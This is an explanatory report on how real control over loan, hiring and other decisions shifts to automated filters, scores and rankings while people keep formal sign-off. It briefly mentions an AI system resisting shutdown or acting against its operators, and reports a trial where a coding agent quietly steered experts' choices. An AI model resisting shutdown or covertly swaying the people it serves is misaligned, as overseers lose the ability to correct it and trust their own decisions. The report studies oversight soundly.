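# How Human Control Erodes When Decision Pipelines Are Automated Step by Step

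## How automated steps entered human decisions

A decision pipeline is a sequence of steps, some automated and some human, that turns a pool of cases into final outcomes. Banks use one to handle loan applications, employers to handle job applications, and social media companies to handle reported posts. A step is automated when a device or program does by itself something that a person used to do. This is close to the definition in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard on human factors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts systems built from fixed rules as automated, along with those built on AI. Its report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit approval among the fields that now rely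 on such systems.

Many of these pipelines keep a person at or near the end, such as a loan officer or a recruiter, who has the recognised authority to approve or reject a case. That person's actual control over the outcome depends on what happens to the case before it reaches them.

### One loan application, handled twice

Take an invented and much simplified case. A self-employed plumber asks a bank for 15,000 euros to replace a van.

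At the first bank, a clerk opens a paper file, chooses which documents to ask for, and reads a year of bank statements. Almost no money came in between March and May, so the clerk makes a phone call and learns that the applicant had broken a wrist. The clerk compares the repayments with a normal month's takings, looks at the jobs booked for the autumn, and approves the loan. A person carries out every step, and the person who signs has read the statements. The process can still be unwise or unfair. Clerks get tired, have favourites and follow rulebooks, and a receptionist who tells people without payslips not to bother applying screens out cases just as a program could.

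At the second bank, a program collects the plumber's transactions and a credit record and sorts each payment into a category, putting cash deposits under "other" instead of "income". A filter, meaning a step that removes cases before a person sees them, rejects anyone whose recorded income is below a set yearly minimum. The plumber's is just above it. A statistical model then assigns a score, a number that estimates how likely the borrower is to miss repayments. The program ranks the week's applications by score, loan officers work down from the top, and an application lapses if nobody opens it within ten days. An officer opens the plumber's on day eight and sees the score, some category totals and a proposed outcome, "decline". The officer would need to give a written reason and get a supervisor's initials to change the outcome, but can accept it with one click, and does.

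A person acted on this application only once, at the end. Earlier, a risk manager picked the income minimum, a programmer at the software vendor decided how to handle cash deposits, and someone in operations set the ten-day limit, but none of them was looking at a particular application. The screen has no field for an injury, so the broken wrist never comes up.

### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers worked out a vocabulary for dividing labour between people and computers well before banks had much use for it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled submersibles with mechanical arms. Divers were near the limit of the depths they could work at, and robots able to do varied jobs on the seabed alone did not exist. The practical course was to put a modest computer between the operator and the machine, and leave planning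 and the higher decisions to the operator. That raised the question of how much to hand over. Sheridan and Verplank answered with a scale of ten levels, which later writers reworded slightly and which runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
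5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
10. The computer acts alone and takes no account of the person.

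The clerk with the paper file works at level 1. The officer with the one-click "decline" works at level 5.

A single number for a whole system, however, doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, an aircraft display might gather and combine data with no human help but leave the choice of manoeuvre entirely to the pilot. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They thought the choice was important because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

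Laid over the second bank, the four stages give a less comfortable picture than the single number.

| Step | Stage | What the program does | What the loan officer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Acquiring information | Fetches and categorises payments | Nothing |
| Filter | All four stages at once | Rejects low recorded incomes and sends the letter | Nothing, unless someone asks about a rejected case |
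| Score | Analysing information | Estimates the risk of missed repayments | Reads the number |
| Ranking | Analysing information | Sets the order of the queue | Starts at the top |
| Proposed outcome | Selecting a decision | Fills in "approve" or "decline" | Accepts it or changes it |
| Letter or payment | Acting | Sends it after the click | Nothing |

A manager at the bank would probably place the system at level 5 on the ten-level scale, which is correct for the last decision. But the filter belongs at level 8, because it rejects applicants and the officer learns of them only by asking. This can go unnoticed even if nobody conceals it, because the filter looks like an intake check and people do not usually think to ask who makes the decisions in one.

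### Why the early stages matter

A person with the right to approve or veto decisions can use it only on the cases that reach them. Suppose the second bank receives 1,000 applications in a month. The filter rejects 300, another 200 lapse at the bottom of the queue, and officers open the remaining 500 and change the proposed outcome in 25. An officer approves every loan the bank makes, but half the applications are rejected or lapse before any officer sees them. In 475 of the others, the officer accepts a proposal based on totals and scores that the officer did not help produce.

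The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) observes that before a system displays a recommendation, it has already determined which data are relevant and drawn inferences from them. The recommendation therefore contains a series of intermediate decisions. If a person accepts it mainly because a computer produced it, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term from the researcher Ben Wagner, and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is operating autonomously.

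Researchers studying AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, have reached a similar view. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) separate authority (which decisions an agent may make) from autonomy (how independently it makes them) in supply chains. They argue that a company already delegates authority when it lets software interpret and prioritise incoming information, before any question of ordering stock arises. In their scheme, software has the most influence when it coordinates work by allocating tasks among several actors. Because the scheme is based on a review of other studies, it helps identify where software can hold authority but does not measure how much it holds.

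Grading a system by its strongest action can miss the early stages of a pipeline entirely. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, surveyed AI systems that help engineers keep online services running, and graded each by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. Of 22 systems built on language models, 14 only advise, 6 choose their own queries but change nothing, and 2 can alter a running service. This is a sensible way to grade the risk of a program breaking something, and by this measure 20 of the 22 leave decisions to engineers. But Zhao and colleagues also describe an early step in which software groups alerts into incidents, and they warn that errors there hide evidence and delay someone taking charge. An engineer could therefore approve every repair without seeing an important alert.

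Automating an early stage does not always do more harm than automating a late one. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a laboratory experiment in which performance on a simulated control task was worse when people and software generated the options jointly than when either did it alone. Automating the choice among options lowered the operators' workload and improved their grasp of the situation, but performance rose only slightly. In that task, then, the stage that people guard most closely was fairly harmless to hand over. The task differs greatly from loan decisions, and the experiment measured how well people performed rather than who was in charge. In both settings, though, the effects depend on which stage is automated and do not simply worsen as the level of automation rises.

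In principle, the early steps lose much of their influence over the decision if the loan officer can open the plumber's statements and someone regularly reads a sample of the filter's rejections. The early steps matter as much as the last one when the person making the final decision cannot review them, or never does.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public discussion describes a person as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), part of the debate on weapons, gives the clearest definitions of these terms.

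With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. The armed drones of that period were an example, since a person made the final decision to fire. Another is a loan that pays out only after an officer clicks to approve it.

When a human is *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. One example would be a bank that pays out automatically after an hour unless an officer cancels the payment.

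A system with the human *out of the loop* acts without any human input, such as an app that grants small loans automatically.

Sources can label the same weapon differently. Human Rights Watch cites two descriptions of the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to a US Army publication, an operator certifies the target, which places the person in the loop. Peter Singer, who writes on robotic warfare, describes an operator with only a veto and half a second to use it. Human Rights Watch classes a weapon as fully autonomous whenever supervision is so limited that the person on the loop is effectively out of it, and Human Rights Watch (2013) kept that usage when comparing its terms with those of the US Defense Department. The department's term, "autonomous weapon system", also includes weapons that a person supervises.

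Phrases like "human in the loop" also fit pipelines poorly because they describe only one action, nearly always the last. The officer who declined the plumber was in the loop by any definition, but the phrase doesn't cover the filter, the score or the queue.

An *override* is a human decision that departs from what the system proposed. If the officer had changed "decline" to "approve", that would have been an override. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats overriding, suspending and disregarding an output as the forms of intervention, and asks institutions to record and analyse every override. People can have the right to override without being free to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers could change the category,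 but the EDPS reports that they had heavy caseloads and little guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade it. A register of overrides also misses cases that no person saw. The checklist partly makes up for this by asking auditors to sample decision logs that contain both positive and negative outcomes. That would catch the second bank's filter, provided the bank logs its rejections as decisions.

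*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. An officer shows it by accepting "decline" although the statements on the next tab show a healthy cash income, or by passing a forged tax return because no warning appeared. An experiment with radiologists, cited by the EDPS, suggests that experience does not reliably protect against it. The term should not cover all heavy reliance on a machine, though some writers use it that way. The EDPS calls it a classic case of automation bias that police officers in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool that graded suspects' risk of reoffending. But officers would also frequently agree with a tool that was usually right. To show bias, one needs cases in which they followed wrong advice.

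Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. A company installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge was writing about control rooms, but the loan officer is in much the same position, checking a scoring model that the employer bought because it was supposed to predict repayment better than loan officers do.

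### Control lost at steps that nobody calls decisions

This section examines the claim that people can lose control of outcomes at steps nobody involved regards as decisions, such as choosing what data to collect, which cases to drop, how to order the rest, and what to write in a box before the officer opens the file. Throughout, the person at the end still has the right to decide.

At the second bank, every component does what its specification requires, the officer can say no at any time, and the process would work the same way with software from the 1990s. This differs from the scenario in which an AI system suddenly seizes control, for example by resisting shutdown or acting against the people who run it.

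Drift is the movement of real control without any decision to hand over the whole of it, while the formal right to decide stays where it was. It also differs from an open choice to automate, which armed forces have made in writing. Human Rights Watch quotes a US Defense Department roadmap for 2011 to 2036 that foresaw "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making" in its unmanned forces, and a plan for ground vehicles whose ultimate goal was full autonomy. These plans may have been reckless, but officials with the authority to make them did so, and critics could read them and object. The roadmap was gradual too, so slowness does not distinguish drift from an open choice. At the bank, the risk manager approved an income minimum, the vendor approved a table of payment categories, and operations approved a ten-day limit, but nobody with the authority to do so ever decided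 that software should settle which self-employed people get loans.

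## Formal authority and real authority

The officer at the second bank had the right to approve the plumber's loan but very little influence over whether the plumber got it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) define *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over decisions. Formal authority can come from a contract, a company charter, custom or the law, while real authority depends mostly on who has the relevant information.

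Their examples all involve people. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. The explanation follows Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials own none of the machinery they work with but can exert substantial control over it. A superior can always overrule a subordinate but has good reason not to when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, so the subordinate can exert this control without deceiving anyone.

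Drift, in these terms, moves real authority to an automated system and leaves formal authority where it was.

### A model with two probabilities

Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works for the principal and looks for projects. ("Agent" here means any subordinate, not an AI agent.) The possible projects look identical until someone investigates, and at least one is bad enough that picking blindly would be foolish. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Either can raise the probability by working harder, at a rising cost. The outcome then depends on who has found out:

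- With probability *E* the principal knows, and picks the project that suits the principal best, whatever the agent recommends.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e* only the agent knows. The agent proposes a personal favourite and the principal approves it, since the alternatives are no project or a blind pick.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) neither knows, and nothing goes ahead.

The agent has real authority in the middle case, which has probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the agent is nearly always informed, with *e* = 0.95, and the principal has *E* = 0.8, the agent's real authority is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. If the principal's workload then grows until *E* is only 0.2, the agent's real authority rises to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, even though the principal keeps the same formal rights and still signs everything.

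The principal's loss from this also depends on α, which measures how closely the two parties' preferences agree. If the principal's best project is worth *B*, the agent's favourite is worth α*B* to the principal on average. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the principal's expected payoff is therefore *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. With *B* = 100, the overload lowers this payoff from 97.1 to 88.4 if α = 0.9, and from 89.5 to 58 if α = 0.5. The same amount of authority has moved in both cases, but the loss is more than three times as large in the second.

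*E* can also fall without overload, because the benefit of raising it is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*, which shrinks as the agent gets better. With α = 0.9, this expression falls from 55 when the agent is informed half the time to 14.5 when *e* = 0.95. A principal with a very good subordinate therefore has little reason to check. In automated pipelines this may matter more than overload, because it can happen simply as the tool improves, without staff cuts or growing caseloads.

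Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal facing a short deadline investigates only cursorily and is more likely to rubber-stamp proposals. They remark that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the thesis arrives usually have to accept it.

Even an uninformed principal can sometimes constrain the agent. In a variant of the model, the principal refuses to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that rules out the worst project. Similarly, a loan officer could insist on seeing the bank statements behind every "decline". Superiors may also deliberately stay out of minor matters to build a reputation for intervening only in important ones. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because such a superior knows enough to intervene, but an outside observer would see a long run of approvals in both cases.

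### Where software differs from a subordinate

The agent in the model has its own interests. It may prefer a different project than the principal does, because a project can bring it perks, new skills, a better career or less work. A credit-scoring program gains nothing from any loan, but other people set its objective, which may be a poor proxy for what the bank wants. Suppose the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but the vendor fitted the program to records in which cash deposits did not count as income. The program will then score people like the plumber too low.

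The arithmetic still holds if α stands for how well the proxy tracks the bank's purpose, but the remedies are different. Aghion and Tirole discuss recruitment, training, career design and pay as ways to bring a subordinate's preferences closer to the principal's. None of these works on a scoring model, so someone has to change its target, data or cut-off instead.

More advanced AI may fit the original model better. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that developers cannot guarantee that their AI agents pursue the intended goals. An AI agent with unintended goals would resemble a subordinate with private interests, although nobody would know what the agent's goals were.

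The analogy is also imperfect when it comes to effort. A human agent works harder when the principal interferes less, so overloading the principal has a benefit. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that the best-run firm always operates with some overload, because this makes its promise not to interfere credible. Holding *e* at 0.95 while *E* fell was therefore a simplification for people. It is about right for software, because a scoring model does not search harder when the officer stops looking, so the bank saves on wages but gains no extra initiative.

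Firms may nevertheless move in that direction. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that gives each task to whichever person or AI system does it at the lowest risk-adjusted cost. Under certain conditions, such a firm ends up with fewer layers of management and more subordinates per manager. The paper does not model how decision rights are divided. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, giving a manager more subordinates lowers *E*, so a reorganisation meant only to save money could also shift real authority.

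Saying that software "has" real authority is also shorthand. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that AI agents shift power within an organisation to whoever controls their objectives and permissions. At the second bank, these people would be the vendor's programmer and the risk manager. This account seems right but incomplete, and it helps identify whom to question. The programmer and the risk manager control the rule, but neither looks at individual applications, so there may be nobody who controls the decision in a particular case.

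Applying the old terms to AI can cause confusion about which side has which kind of authority. In Aghion and Tirole's account, superior information gives a subordinate real authority without formal authority. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) instead links the AI's superior information to formal authority and the worker's judgement of context to real authority. Its question of whether organisations let workers use that judgement is still a good one.

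### Keeping matters off the agenda

Aghion and Tirole's principal at least receives a proposal. In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people can also exercise power by keeping a matter from coming up for decision, an outcome they called a "nondecision". They described this as a second face of power and argued that colleagues who studied only the winners of open disputes had missed it. If a town council never discusses the smoke from the local factory, for example, the factory owner's power doesn't appear in the council's voting record.

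Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, found the concept suggestive but confused, because it does not separate covert control by particular people from a general bias in how a community works. Debnam also thought that the ordinary study of decisions could serve the same purpose. The second bank's filter kept 300 applications from the officers, but nobody installed it to hide them, so it is closer to a bias than to covert control. Unlike the council's silence, a filter runs at a definite moment and can log each rejection, so an investigator who recognizes filtering as a decision can study it as one.

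Besides removing cases, software can compose the list of options. The party without formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's model does something similar when it chooses which of its findings to pass on. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) applies the point to research done jointly by people and AI. Whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives others see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. The size of that effect can be calculated, as a later part of this report does for hiring. Zheng and colleagues consider human approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate the decision. Otherwise, approval risks becoming a formality. These conditions are sensible, but they help less when an option is missing altogether, because a person has to suspect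 a gap before asking for a check.

An option may be missing because of choices made outside the organisation. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, considers companies that consult commercial language models about management decisions. Park argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the final sign-off. The company can change its prompts and workflows, but not the training by which the vendor steered the model toward certain values. It therefore delegates judgement to a system whose limits a vendor has already set, which Park calls "stacked delegation".

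Park also states the idea mathematically. Suppose a model normally recommends option B with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, and the vendor's training limits how far its recommendations can move from that starting point when circumstances change. The distance to even odds is −½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)), measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. This is 0.51 for *p* = 0.90 and 1.61 for *p* = 0.99. A model that leans 99 to 1 therefore needs about three times as much leeway as one that leans 9 to 1 before new facts can bring it even to a toss-up.

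To test whether training has this effect, Park gave 20 two-option scenarios to versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after that training. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave legitimate reasons to. The experiments examined models' recommendations, not managers' decisions, and a manager who already has the other option in mind can still choose it. The danger is greater for managers who rely on the model to identify the options.

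### Would a different human judgement have changed the outcome?

When people say that software "makes decisions", they can easily confuse advice, influence, delegation and control. One way to help distinguish them is to ask whether the outcome of a case would have been different if the person involved had judged it differently.

When the score is *advice*, the outcome depends on the officer's judgment. The officer reads the plumber's statements, considers the score and decides, and an officer with a better opinion of the plumber's business would have approved the loan. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI, found this arrangement in healthcare, where systems flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses and clinicians made the final decision.

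The answer is the same for *influence*, but here the tool has helped to form the officer's judgement. An officer who has just read "decline" may see three months without income as a warning, while one who has read "approve" may see them as bad luck. Either officer could still have changed the outcome by thinking differently, but the tool's proposal made that less likely.

Under *delegation*, a worker's disagreement does not change the decision, and someone entitled to do so has arranged it that way. In finance, *From Tool to Agent* found underwriting systems that produced approvals and denials, which workers then had to explain to customers. A worker who privately disagreed with a denial would not have altered it. The arrangement can also change over time. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that continually adjusts an AI system's authority as evidence about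 the system accumulates. A firm that adopted such a policy would be delegating openly, even if the division of authority changed every week, because it had chosen the rule for changing it.

A person has *control* over an outcome to the extent that their judgement makes a difference to it. Philosophers and lawyers require more than this to call control meaningful, but this definition is enough to identify drift. Drift has occurred when a different judgement would matter under the rules but not in practice, and nobody decided that the person's judgement should stop mattering.

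When an officer clicks "decline" without reading the case, a different click would have changed the outcome, but the officer has not exercised judgement. If officers have forty seconds per case and a screen that shows only totals, two officers with opposite views of self-employed borrowers might accept the same proposals because they have no opportunity to apply those views. A bank could check this by giving identical cases, under identical conditions, to officers known to disagree, and comparing the outcomes. This test doesn't apply to the 300 applications that the filter rejected, because no officer decided them.

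Researchers can also vary the proposal instead of the person. In a randomised trial that Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that in such work the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. For each of four analytical choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option. The participants did not know about the coin flips.

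They went with the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. The flip for the final recommendation had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect of about 17 percentage points. But the flips for the earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This last analysis was exploratory, but if it holds up, the agent affected the final recommendation mainly through the earlier choices.

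Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. Some participants may simply have found its case persuasive. Their own accounts would not have been a reliable record of what had happened. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

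### What an override rate can show

An override rate is easy to collect and proves little, especially when it is low.

Suppose a tool proposes "approve" or "decline" in 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Two reviewers each go through all 1,000 and override 10. The first overrides only errors. The second picks 10 cases at random and, because 5% of the proposals are wrong, corrects half an error on average.

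| | Reviewer who overrides only errors | Reviewer who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Tool errors corrected | 10 of 50 | About 0.5 of 50 |
| Share of tool errors corrected | 20% | About 1% |
| Correct proposals spoiled | 0 | About 9.5 |
| Wrong outcomes at the end | 40 | About 59 |

Both reviewers have the same override rate, although the second produces worse results than the tool would alone. The useful measure is the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer corrects, reported alongside the number of correct proposals the reviewer wrongly reverses. The second number is needed because a reviewer who reversed all 1,000 proposals would correct all 50 errors but create 950 new ones. A low override rate can also accompany excellent review. If the tool made only five errors in 1,000 proposals and the reviewer reversed exactly those five, the rate would be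 0.5%.

The errors counted should include those from earlier steps. If 20 of the 50 errors are wrong rejections by a filter, and no reviewer opens its rejections, even a perfect reviewer could correct only 30, or 60%.

Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that subordinates may not make proposals they know will fail. A manager who never overrules anyone may therefore have a great deal of real authority. Similarly, if a vendor keeps refitting a tool to the officers' past decisions, the tool will increasingly propose what the officers would have chosen anyway, and they will override it less often even though their standards still shape the results.

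To calculate the share of errors corrected, an organisation has to know which proposals were wrong, and often it doesn't. A bank that declines a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. One solution is to plant errors. Pistillo and colleagues, who cite Aghion and Tirole on how readily principals ratify what their agents prepare, write about AI companies that let AI agents do more and more of their research. They propose giving people deliberately flawed AI proposals in the decisions a company reserves for them, and measuring the share they override. Outside AI, the US Transportation Security Administration already projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to test samples without being told the known results.

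Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate everyday performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. The tests also cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. They require a right answer too, and choices like those in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial have none, because both options are defensible. For these choices, randomising what the tool recommends is a better way to measure how much of the decision the person still makes.

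## Filtering and hiring

Recruitment software filters out applicants before anyone sees them when it rejects those without a degree or passes only the fifty highest scorers to the hiring manager. Like the loan officer at the second bank, the manager can refuse anyone on the list but cannot choose someone the software has removed.

### What a veto is worth

School budget votes illustrate how little a veto may achieve. In some American states, officials draw up a budget and residents can only accept or reject it. If residents reject it, a fallback set by law applies, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models such votes, assuming that the officials want to spend as much as possible and know what voters will accept.

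Take a single voter whose ideal budget is 5 and whose fallback is 1. Suppose the voter minds overspending and underspending equally. The fallback is 4 too low, so the voter will accept anything up to 9, which is 4 too high. An official who wants 10 proposes 9 and gets it. (Romer and Rosenthal let an indifferent voter vote yes. Their general result does not need the symmetry, but the figure of 9 does.)

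The voter could have said no, yet the result is as far from 5 as if nobody had proposed anything, because the veto only rules out results worse than the fallback. The worse the fallback is for the voter, the more the official can get. With a fallback of 0 the official could get 10, with a fallback of 3 no more than 7, and with a fallback of 5 no increase. Romer and Rosenthal draw the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking, because the officials can then no longer threaten them with a budget of zero.

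Sending proposals back does not always help. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who can return with a new proposal after each vote. Under a condition that holds for many kinds of policy, the proposer gets a favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was, even though the voters foresee this. The result concerns group votes, so it does not apply directly to a single manager.

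For a hiring manager, the fallback is usually an empty post, so a manager whose team is two people short will accept someone much weaker than the best applicant. The comparison is loose, because a screening program doesn't want a large budget or anything else, and its mistakes can go in any direction. A shortlist also offers several people to choose from. More importantly, the manager may be able to open the rejected applications. If that takes ten minutes, the fallback is a quick search instead of a vacancy, and the filter loses most of its influence over who gets hired, but if it takes a week, the manager will probably hire from the list.

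### Measuring selection in bits

Information theory provides a rough measure of how much of the choosing a filter does. Halving a pool of candidates takes one bit of information, so picking one person out of 1,000 takes log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits. If a tool passes 50 of the 1,000 and a manager hires one of those, the tool contributes log₂(1,000/50) ≈ 4.3 bits and the manager log₂(50) ≈ 5.6. The tool's share grows as the list gets shorter.

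| Applicants on the shortlist | Bits from the tool | Bits from the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 |

An employer that cuts its shortlists from 50 to 5 to save interviewing time raises the tool's share of the selection from under half to about three quarters. Nobody's formal authority changes, because the manager has the same right to refuse in every row.

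This measure assumes that every applicant is equally likely to get the job before anyone reviews the applications, which is rarely true. Suppose a nursing post requires a licence and 900 of the 1,000 applicants do not have one. A filter that removes those 900 supplies 3.3 bits, but it takes no real choice away from the manager, who would have rejected them all anyway.

Bits also measure how much a filter narrows the pool, regardless of how well it chooses. A lottery that draws 50 names supplies 4.3 bits, and so does a careful model that passes 50. The lottery has a 5% chance of including the person the manager would have picked from the full pile, while a model that tracks the manager's standards closely might nearly always include that person. The number of bits shows how much a filter could change the result. To learn whether it did, the employer would have to show the manager some of the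 people it removed.

### How far recruiters look

Recruiters who can search a whole CV database still view only a small part of it. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 of these searches from April 2023 to July 2025. On average, a recruiter viewed 106 CVs, clicked on 24 and contacted 23 people. Narrowing the database to 106 CVs took about 10.7 bits of selection, and narrowing those to 23 people took another 2.2. The software did only part of the first narrowing, because the recruiters wrote the search queries and set the filters themselves.

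Employers on online freelance platforms leave many of the applications they receive unread, according to click data in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). To estimate which applications employers saw, the paper assumes that they are more likely to consider early and highly ranked ones, so it is not independent evidence that rank matters.

A low rank does not always rule an applicant out when there are fewer applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Fabris and colleagues in which applicants ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time. But a person who sees an application may not judge it independently. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington résumé experiment, people's choices closely followed even biased suggestions.

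None of these studies measures how often employers open applications that software has already rejected. Employers whose systems record who opens each application could calculate this from their own records.

### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues' own study, led from Stanford, is much larger. It covers about 3.4 million people who sent 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The records come from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. Pymetrics supplied them under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

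Applicants screened by pymetrics play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role play from how random people in its database play. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 becomes "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications got that result. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees serve as examples, and a manager who nominates 50 good salespeople may not think of this as rejecting anyone.

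The data include the tool's recommendations but not whom the employers interviewed or hired. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. The inference is reasonable, but they acknowledge that they do not know how hiring managers used the recommendations. Their summary for a general audience, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), describes the tools less carefully, as shutting the same people out of jobs.

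Pymetrics supplied little of the information needed to choose the person hired, but it may have made the final decision on about four in ten applications. Choosing one person from 2,404 takes 11.2 bits of information, and a tool that recommends 58% of applicants supplies only 0.8 bits. If Bommasani and colleagues are right that employers rejected everyone the tool did not recommend, it decided the outcome for the other 42%.

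American regulators use a "four-fifths rule" to flag for scrutiny any hiring process that selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group, if the difference is also statistically significant. With all positions combined, pymetrics passed, recommending 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

The results were worse when broken down by position. The rule flagged 10.6% of the positions tested for Black applicants and 5.3% of those tested for Asian applicants. The flagged positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants'. If the tool had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

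Pooling data across jobs can hide a disparity in one job behind the opposite disparity in another. Suppose a tool recommends 30% of Black and 50% of white applicants for an office job, and 60% and 50% for a warehouse job, with each group's applicants split equally between the jobs. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.6 for the office job, but the pooled rates are 45% and 50%, a ratio of 0.9. Bommasani and colleagues note that official guidance for New York City's hiring-tool law appears to pool data in this way.

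Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the study probably undercounts flagged positions. Bommasani and colleagues also could not test whether the scores predicted good work. A flagged disparity can justify an investigation but does not by itself make a hiring practice illegal.

*Rejection everywhere.* Some of the same researchers had predicted in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that employers who share software would tend to reject the same people. In the pymetrics data, 10% of those who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. At the average rejection rate, four independent decisions would produce that result for only about 3%. The study's own baseline is more exact because it uses each position's actual rejection rate. The observed share of applicants rejected everywhere exceeded that baseline for every number of applications. Even among people who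 applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

This is partly because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 12 of the games are the same for every position, so one poor set of results can count against someone at several employers. In rarer cases, two employers used the same model, so a second application could only repeat the first result.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, assuming that companies decided independently predicted very well how often applicants were rejected everywhere. But this comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues wrote their applications to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ, and a weak applicant will fail at many employers even if each judges separately.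 Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they showed that the same people tended to fail repeatedly, but not how much of this came from employers sharing a vendor.

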